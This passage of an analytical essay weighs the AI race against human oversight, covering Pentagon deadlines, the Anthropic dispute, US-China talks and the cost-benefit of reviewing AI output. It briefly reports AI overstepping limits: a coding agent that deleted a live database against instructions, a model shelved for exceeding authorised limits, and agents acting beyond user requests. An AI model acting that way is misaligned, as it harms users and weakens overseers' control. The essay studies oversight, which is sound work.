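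Developers usually test a model before releasing it, so the Pentagon's 30 days come on top of that testing. But a company's own tests may reveal little about how well a model ranks bombing targets, and some problems take more than a month to find, as reportedly happened with GPT-4.

Hegseth also made the comparison between war and AI development an instruction, telling staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He chose the 30-day deadline himself, whereas in a missile attack the enemy sets it. The unclassified text names no rival country. He attributed the race to fast commercial innovation in America's private sector, and claimed that the American military was already ahead of its adversaries. If so, the Pentagon could use some of its lead for testing. Refusing makes sense if a rival is close behind or the lead could vanish quickly, but the public text contains no evidence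 of either, though its classified annexes may.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In the same memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses.

Anthropic, which already supplied Claude to the Pentagon, refused to drop two such rules, which banned using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

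On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The war with Iran began the next day, while American staff were still using Claude in Maven. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

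The pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, the Pentagon, and competition strengthened the Pentagon's position because another supplier was available. Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned Claude's speed. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the Pentagon's change of supplier didn't necessarily remove the limits. But a company can keep such a limit much more easily if its competitors insist on the same one.

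### Trump's case against slowing down

Two days after Amodei called for slower development in September, the New York Times reported that Trump thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan from that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his claim that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Later in September he wrote on social media that AI should be left as it was, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026). By then he was calling AI "super intelligence", or SI.

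The slogan assumes that the race has an end and that losers can't recover. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Some writers think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate the world. It might, for example, find and destroy a rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, and losing the race would be much less like losing a war.

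Trump objects to regulation on economic as well as military grounds. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November he told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A company could make the same objection even if China had no AI industry.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, during training and use. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would assess it, and a committee of the company's board would oversee both.

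The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord sets no waiting period before release and no limit on the pace of development, so a company could comply fully while still racing its competitors.

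Earlier, in June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). By 9 September the administration still hadn't published the review framework, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell how long a review would last or what would happen if a model did badly.

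Even so, the accord is evidence against the idea that rivalry with China rules out all controls, since Trump signed it about two weeks after repeating his slogan about winning. Its weakness is that it states no penalty for companies that skimp on audits. Congress could remove the advantage of skimping by making the same audits compulsory for every American developer. On 4 October Trump instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep the country in the lead. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, around the start of February 2027.

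### China's statements and rules

Xi has consistently spoken of keeping AI under control. During his visit to Washington in September, he said AI should remain under human control and benefit the public. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

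Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show what the Chinese armed forces are doing. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, says the PLA has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him warning that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

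China's rules for AI services are better evidence that a government can regulate during a race. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, data and users' rights. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models under these rules.

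Every competitor has to do this testing, but much of it concerns politically forbidden content. The 2023 rules also exempt research and systems that the public can't use, so they don't cover military AI or a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own researchers. "Control" here also largely means the government's control over companies and what their users read, which is different from being able to stop an AI system that misbehaves.

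### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next talks in November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

The two accounts of the deal match on these points but differ on the name. The White House called it a dialogue on superintelligence and said both countries had agreed to use that term. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

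Each side also has its own explanation for why the other wants to talk. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were leading, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports. Chinese state media and commentators offered the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). If both sides think the weaker party is the one that needs an agreement, each has a reason to improve its position before conceding anything.

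In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the planned talks to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place there.

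Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

Nobody has said what counts as a major action or what involvement means. A president who orders an air campaign is involved in it, even if software picks every target and officers approve each one in 20 seconds. Firing a ship's automatic gun probably doesn't count as a major action. As Bessent described it, the agreement would therefore permit nearly every system that the two armed forces are known to use. It may matter most for decisions to start a war or launch a large attack, including the nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had already agreed to leave to people.

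Bessent described this promise and the wider race as two very different issues, and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he considered American companies' lead the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. In effect, the two governments have promised restraint in how fast military AI operates while continuing to compete over how fast they develop AI. Reaction times alone would suggest the reverse, since development leaves far more time to stop and reconsider.

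### Nobody above the states

The fifth condition of the military argument is that nobody can enforce a common limit. This is almost as true of rival states in peacetime as it is in war. No organisation can make both the United States and China pause AI training, and each can veto compulsory measures against itself in the UN Security Council. The United States also opposes creating an organisation with that power. In February its delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

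A government that expects its rival to keep developing AI quickly has a reason to do the same, even if it would prefer that both slowed down. But states have kept some agreements without an enforcer. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their missile defences under a treaty from 1972 until the Americans withdrew in 2002. Each could watch for cheating and respond by building more.

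A shared danger gives states another reason for restraint. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence, a rival could get there first, the contest could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. Losing control would harm the winner as well as the loser. As in the race models, this favours restraint only if governments believe in the danger and think slowing down would reduce it. Some harms are not shared, however. If a Chinese model helps someone attack American banks, the United States bears most of the loss, and Bessent's answer is a faster American industry.

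Governments can observe part of a rival's AI development. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that satellites can see. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. A satellite picture shows how large a data centre is, but it doesn't show whether the owner is training a model there or how carefully anyone tests that model.

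In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in which chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors could later compare a sample of these records with the developer's account of the training. This requires suitable chips and a government willing to admit inspectors. American export controls could make such monitoring harder. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own. As Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, American sales records cover less of their computing power.

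Regulation within each country has continued during the rivalry. Besides China's rules, a Californian law took effect in January 2026 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The US federal government has pushed the other way, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a December 2025 order intended to protect American AI from the cost of differing state laws. These cases show that a country can require some testing and disclosure without dropping out of the race, but neither California nor China has ordered its developers to slow down, so we can't tell from them whether a country could accept a long delay.

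### Does calling it an arms race make it one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It could make governments fearful and less willing to cooperate, and so help start a real race, which could lead developers to neglect safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that the winner might gain too much power.

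In 2021, Scharre objected to the term "arms race" partly because of how it is defined. Scholars usually reserve it for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast against each other, and military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre still expected rivalry to tempt armed forces to skimp on testing, so the concern about oversight remains even if the label is wrong.

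The label "AI arms race" is easier to defend in 2026. Hegseth used the phrase in an official order and promised substantial spending on computing power. Two years earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The United States is also doing more than claiming a lead, since its chip controls are meant to hold a rival back.

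But much of the money is still private. Hegseth's plan relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing, mostly to win customers. Those companies can also gain from talk of a race. In August Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would help Meta whether or not they made the country safer.

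An arms race also needs a second side, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking it. The chip controls are the best place to look for the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that tighter controls will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and the small number of orders for Nvidia's chips fits that prediction. But China was trying to make more of its own chips before the United States imposed broad controls in 2022, so the controls have probably only sped up that effort.

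## When control is a competitive advantage

The strongest reply to the competitive-necessity argument is that control also helps a side win, although governments and companies that fear falling behind tend to treat oversight as a burden. A system that its owner can predict, limit, stop and correct can be worth more than a faster one that the owner can't control, because the owner can trust it with more valuable work and loses less when it fails. For example, OpenAI shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, so building it quickly brought the company no sales.

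This doesn't mean that a person should check everything. Checking takes time and people miss errors, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how many errors it catches, which differ greatly between tasks.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a decision before anyone acts on it pays when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of delay

The left side is the loss a reviewer can expect to prevent. The cost of delay includes the reviewer's time. The figures in both examples are invented.

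| | Isolating a server | Merging a code change |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI is wrong | 2% | 3% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 60% |
| Loss per error | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss prevented per review | $800 | $1,800 |
| Cost of delay | $5,000 | $200 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

Waiting to isolate the server is expensive because an intruder may spread in the meantime. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $1,000. If the cost of a 30-minute delay builds up evenly, the review would have to take less than five minutes to save more than it costs. The company does better to isolate the server first and review the decision afterwards, provided it can undo the isolation.

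Competition affects this calculation mainly by raising the cost of delay. For the code change, a rival would have to make each delay nine times as expensive before the company gained by dropping review. Evidence that review is slow is therefore not enough to show that competition rules it out.

Review saves less as AI improves. If nothing else changes, reviewing code costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate falls below one in 300. Review also saves less when reviewers are tired, though at a 3% error rate they would have to miss more than 93% of errors before it stopped being worth the cost. The two effects matter more together. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves $300 per code change, but one who catches 30% saves only $150, which is less than the delay costs.

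A company that trusts its AI more may also give it bigger tasks. If the loss per error rises to $1 million, reviewing code saves money until the error rate falls below one in 3,000.

A reviewer can also catch more errors by checking for longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should spend checking an AI's draft. In his example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed mistake takes up 600 minutes later. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. Above that level, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time lets mistakes through in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

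Trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose an AI makes frequent mistakes and a worker believes it is ten times as reliable as it is. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but the organisation loses about 33 minutes because it must deal with the extra mistakes. If the worker instead underestimates the AI's reliability tenfold, the loss is only seven minutes.

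These figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people find mistakes. He tested the idea on an AI reviewer by telling it that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used only one AI model as the reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

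### How many errors reviewers catch

Estimates of the share of errors that human reviewers catch vary widely. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost nine tenths. In an experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The difference may be partly because a faulty transcript often reads like nonsense, whereas a fluent message gives the reader fewer clues that something is wrong.

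Even expert reviewers can miss expensive errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer cited non-existent cases and neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed. The court relied on those cases in an order that an appeals court later threw out. But review can save money even if it misses most errors. In the invented code example, a reviewer who caught only a quarter of the errors would save $750 per change.

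A reviewer can also add errors by overruling a machine that was right, so the rule should use the net share of errors removed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

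One of the studies they analysed used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | Net share of the AI's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 90% correct | 63% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 69% correct | −15% |

Involving a human in the hotel task would have been a mistake even if it had been free and instant. As AI improves, more tasks will be like that one, and this is a better argument for removing reviewers than any argument based on reaction time.

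The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for that comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task. A reviewer may therefore add more by checking something the AI can't, such as whether its map is out of date, than by repeating its whole judgement.

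These averages can also hide the most serious errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if he prevents one disaster a year.

Some reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice and could change their answer. Those with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people defer more, though switching was often correct.

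In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Military training may explain the gap, but so might the timing, since the public had taken the test three years earlier.

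The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it counts everyone who didn't change their answer, apparently including people whose first answer already matched the advice. Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

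Reviewers also change as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The study didn't measure code quality, so either fatigue or better code could explain these changes.

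Companies can improve review instead of just keeping or dropping it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI tool helped people check court cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter, which improves both sides of the break-even rule.

Several AI checkers together may also catch errors that one misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which could use up much of the time the checkers save.

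Laboratory results are only a rough guide to workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. A company can get a better figure for the rule by planting errors in its own work, as a commander could do in exercises.

### Why an army might prefer the slower system

A commander's plans depend on what his own weapons will do. At Loos in September 1915, the British army released chlorine gas from cylinders, and in places the wind blew it back over British troops. Armies kept using gas afterwards but relied increasingly on shells, which depended less on the wind. They wanted a weapon they could control because it was more useful, whatever they thought of its morality.

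There is less direct evidence that today's commanders avoid AI they can't predict. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a source described as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when the source was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. Future officers may therefore make more use of a well-tested system, but the cadets were answering a survey and faced no physical danger.

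Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but can't replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised his men to fire when snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he still wants a person to decide. His experience is good evidence that commanders need better information, but not that they judge better than machines, since he had plenty of information and made the mistake himself.

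Oversight can also help an army keep allies and public support. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, a legal adviser in British targeting considers whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. For instance, a lawful strike on an enemy commander might end secret ceasefire talks or divide a coalition, and ranking targets faster doesn't settle whether to carry it out.

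The article accepts that armies can't keep their current form of review at the pace of the war with Iran. It proposes using AI to challenge each recommended strike, so that people can make better judgements in the time they have.

The break-even rule should count lost allies and lost local cooperation in the loss per error, and these losses could make review worthwhile even when it lets some targets escape. But the article doesn't estimate how much support an army loses after a mistaken strike. The argument is also weaker for an army close to defeat, which may have to accept a loss of goodwill to survive.

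### What customers, courts and insurers reward

Companies have commercial reasons to sell safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list three: customers will pay more for safe products, courts can make careless companies pay damages, and regulators can punish them. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't all race to cut safety. They think the most plausible answer is that these pressures make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

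AI errors have cost companies money or forced them to add controls. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. That October, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references and had been prepared partly with AI.

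Many businesses also keep their AI agents under close control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Their owners evidently thought the oversight was worth the lost speed, perhaps because the agents weren't yet reliable enough to run longer.

Liability and insurance are changing too. A revised EU liability directive covers defective software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company without cover has more to lose from an error and so more reason to prevent it. But insurers that exclude all generative AI don't reward careful companies with lower premiums.

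These rewards depend on customers being able to recognise a safer product. Askell and colleagues warn that buyers will struggle to judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that its developer may not know either. Buyers may not discover a faulty off switch until they need it. Controllability then brings developers few extra sales, even if buyers want it.

The incentive to review weakens further when outsiders bear some of the harm. Suppose the company in the code example bears only a tenth of the $100,000 loss from each error, and the public bears the rest. Review now saves the company $180 but costs it $200, so the company stops reviewing. Society loses $1,600 for each skipped review, because spending $200 would have prevented $1,800 of expected harm. A company also can't pay more in damages than it and its insurers have, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters.

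American railways had a similar problem in the nineteenth century. They soon fitted air brakes to passenger trains, where better control allowed higher speeds and protected paying customers. Freight companies were much slower to pay for them, and many workers died climbing along the roofs of moving wagons to turn the brakes by hand. Congress required air brakes on trains in 1893, so a careful railway no longer bore a cost that its competitors avoided.

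AI could also develop too quickly for these incentives to work. Askell and colleagues note that a company that suddenly gained a lead of many years might become powerful enough to ignore customers and courts. If customers could no longer go elsewhere, competition would not reward the company for keeping its AI under control.

### Controls that don't slow the system

Much of the conflict between speed and control comes from asking a person to approve each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed ways to control AI agents and found that only this category pauses the agent to wait for a human decision. A person can instead approve a whole plan once, limit in advance what the agent may spend or delete, or check a sample of its work afterwards. An off switch doesn't slow the agent until someone uses it.

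When a control causes almost no delay, the right side of the break-even rule is close to zero, so the control is worth having even if errors are rare. Its owner also has little reason to remove it to keep up with a fast rival. Automatic limits on the size of stock-market orders are an example, although they still take a few millionths of a second.

Limits set in advance work only if people are willing to set them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The advance rules cut interruptions from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted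 behaviour blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

The rules failed mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules, a person had approved 133. Choosing "never" would often have been a poor solution too, because three of the four categories also included actions the task required. A limit such as "spend no more than $50" might have worked better than allowing or forbidding all spending, but the experiment didn't test one.

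Frequent approval requests can also lead people to give up control altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that each request should show whether the user can undo the action. Both ideas would help people focus on the most harmful errors.

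### If AI becomes reliable enough

Human review may stop being an advantage in some kinds of work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI have set up agents to develop software with little or no human involvement. In the invented code example, dropping human review would make sense once the AI made fewer than one error in 300 changes.

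The company would first need evidence that the AI was that good. To be 95% confident by Lijo's method, it would have to check about 900 changes in a row and find no errors. A busy company could do that within months. But if an error could cost $100 million, review would be worth its cost until the error rate fell below one in 300,000, and the company would have to check about 900,000 changes without finding an error. It would probably have replaced the AI with a newer model long before then. A good record is therefore the weakest evidence about the rare disasters that matter most, although a human reviewer might not catch those either.

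Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system gave better warning of when it might be wrong. If so, a developer can reduce how much review a system needs, and so make it faster to use, without making it more accurate.

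Even a company with a very reliable AI has reason to keep reviewing a random sample of the AI's work. If it stops checking, it will no longer know whether the error rate that justified stopping has changed.
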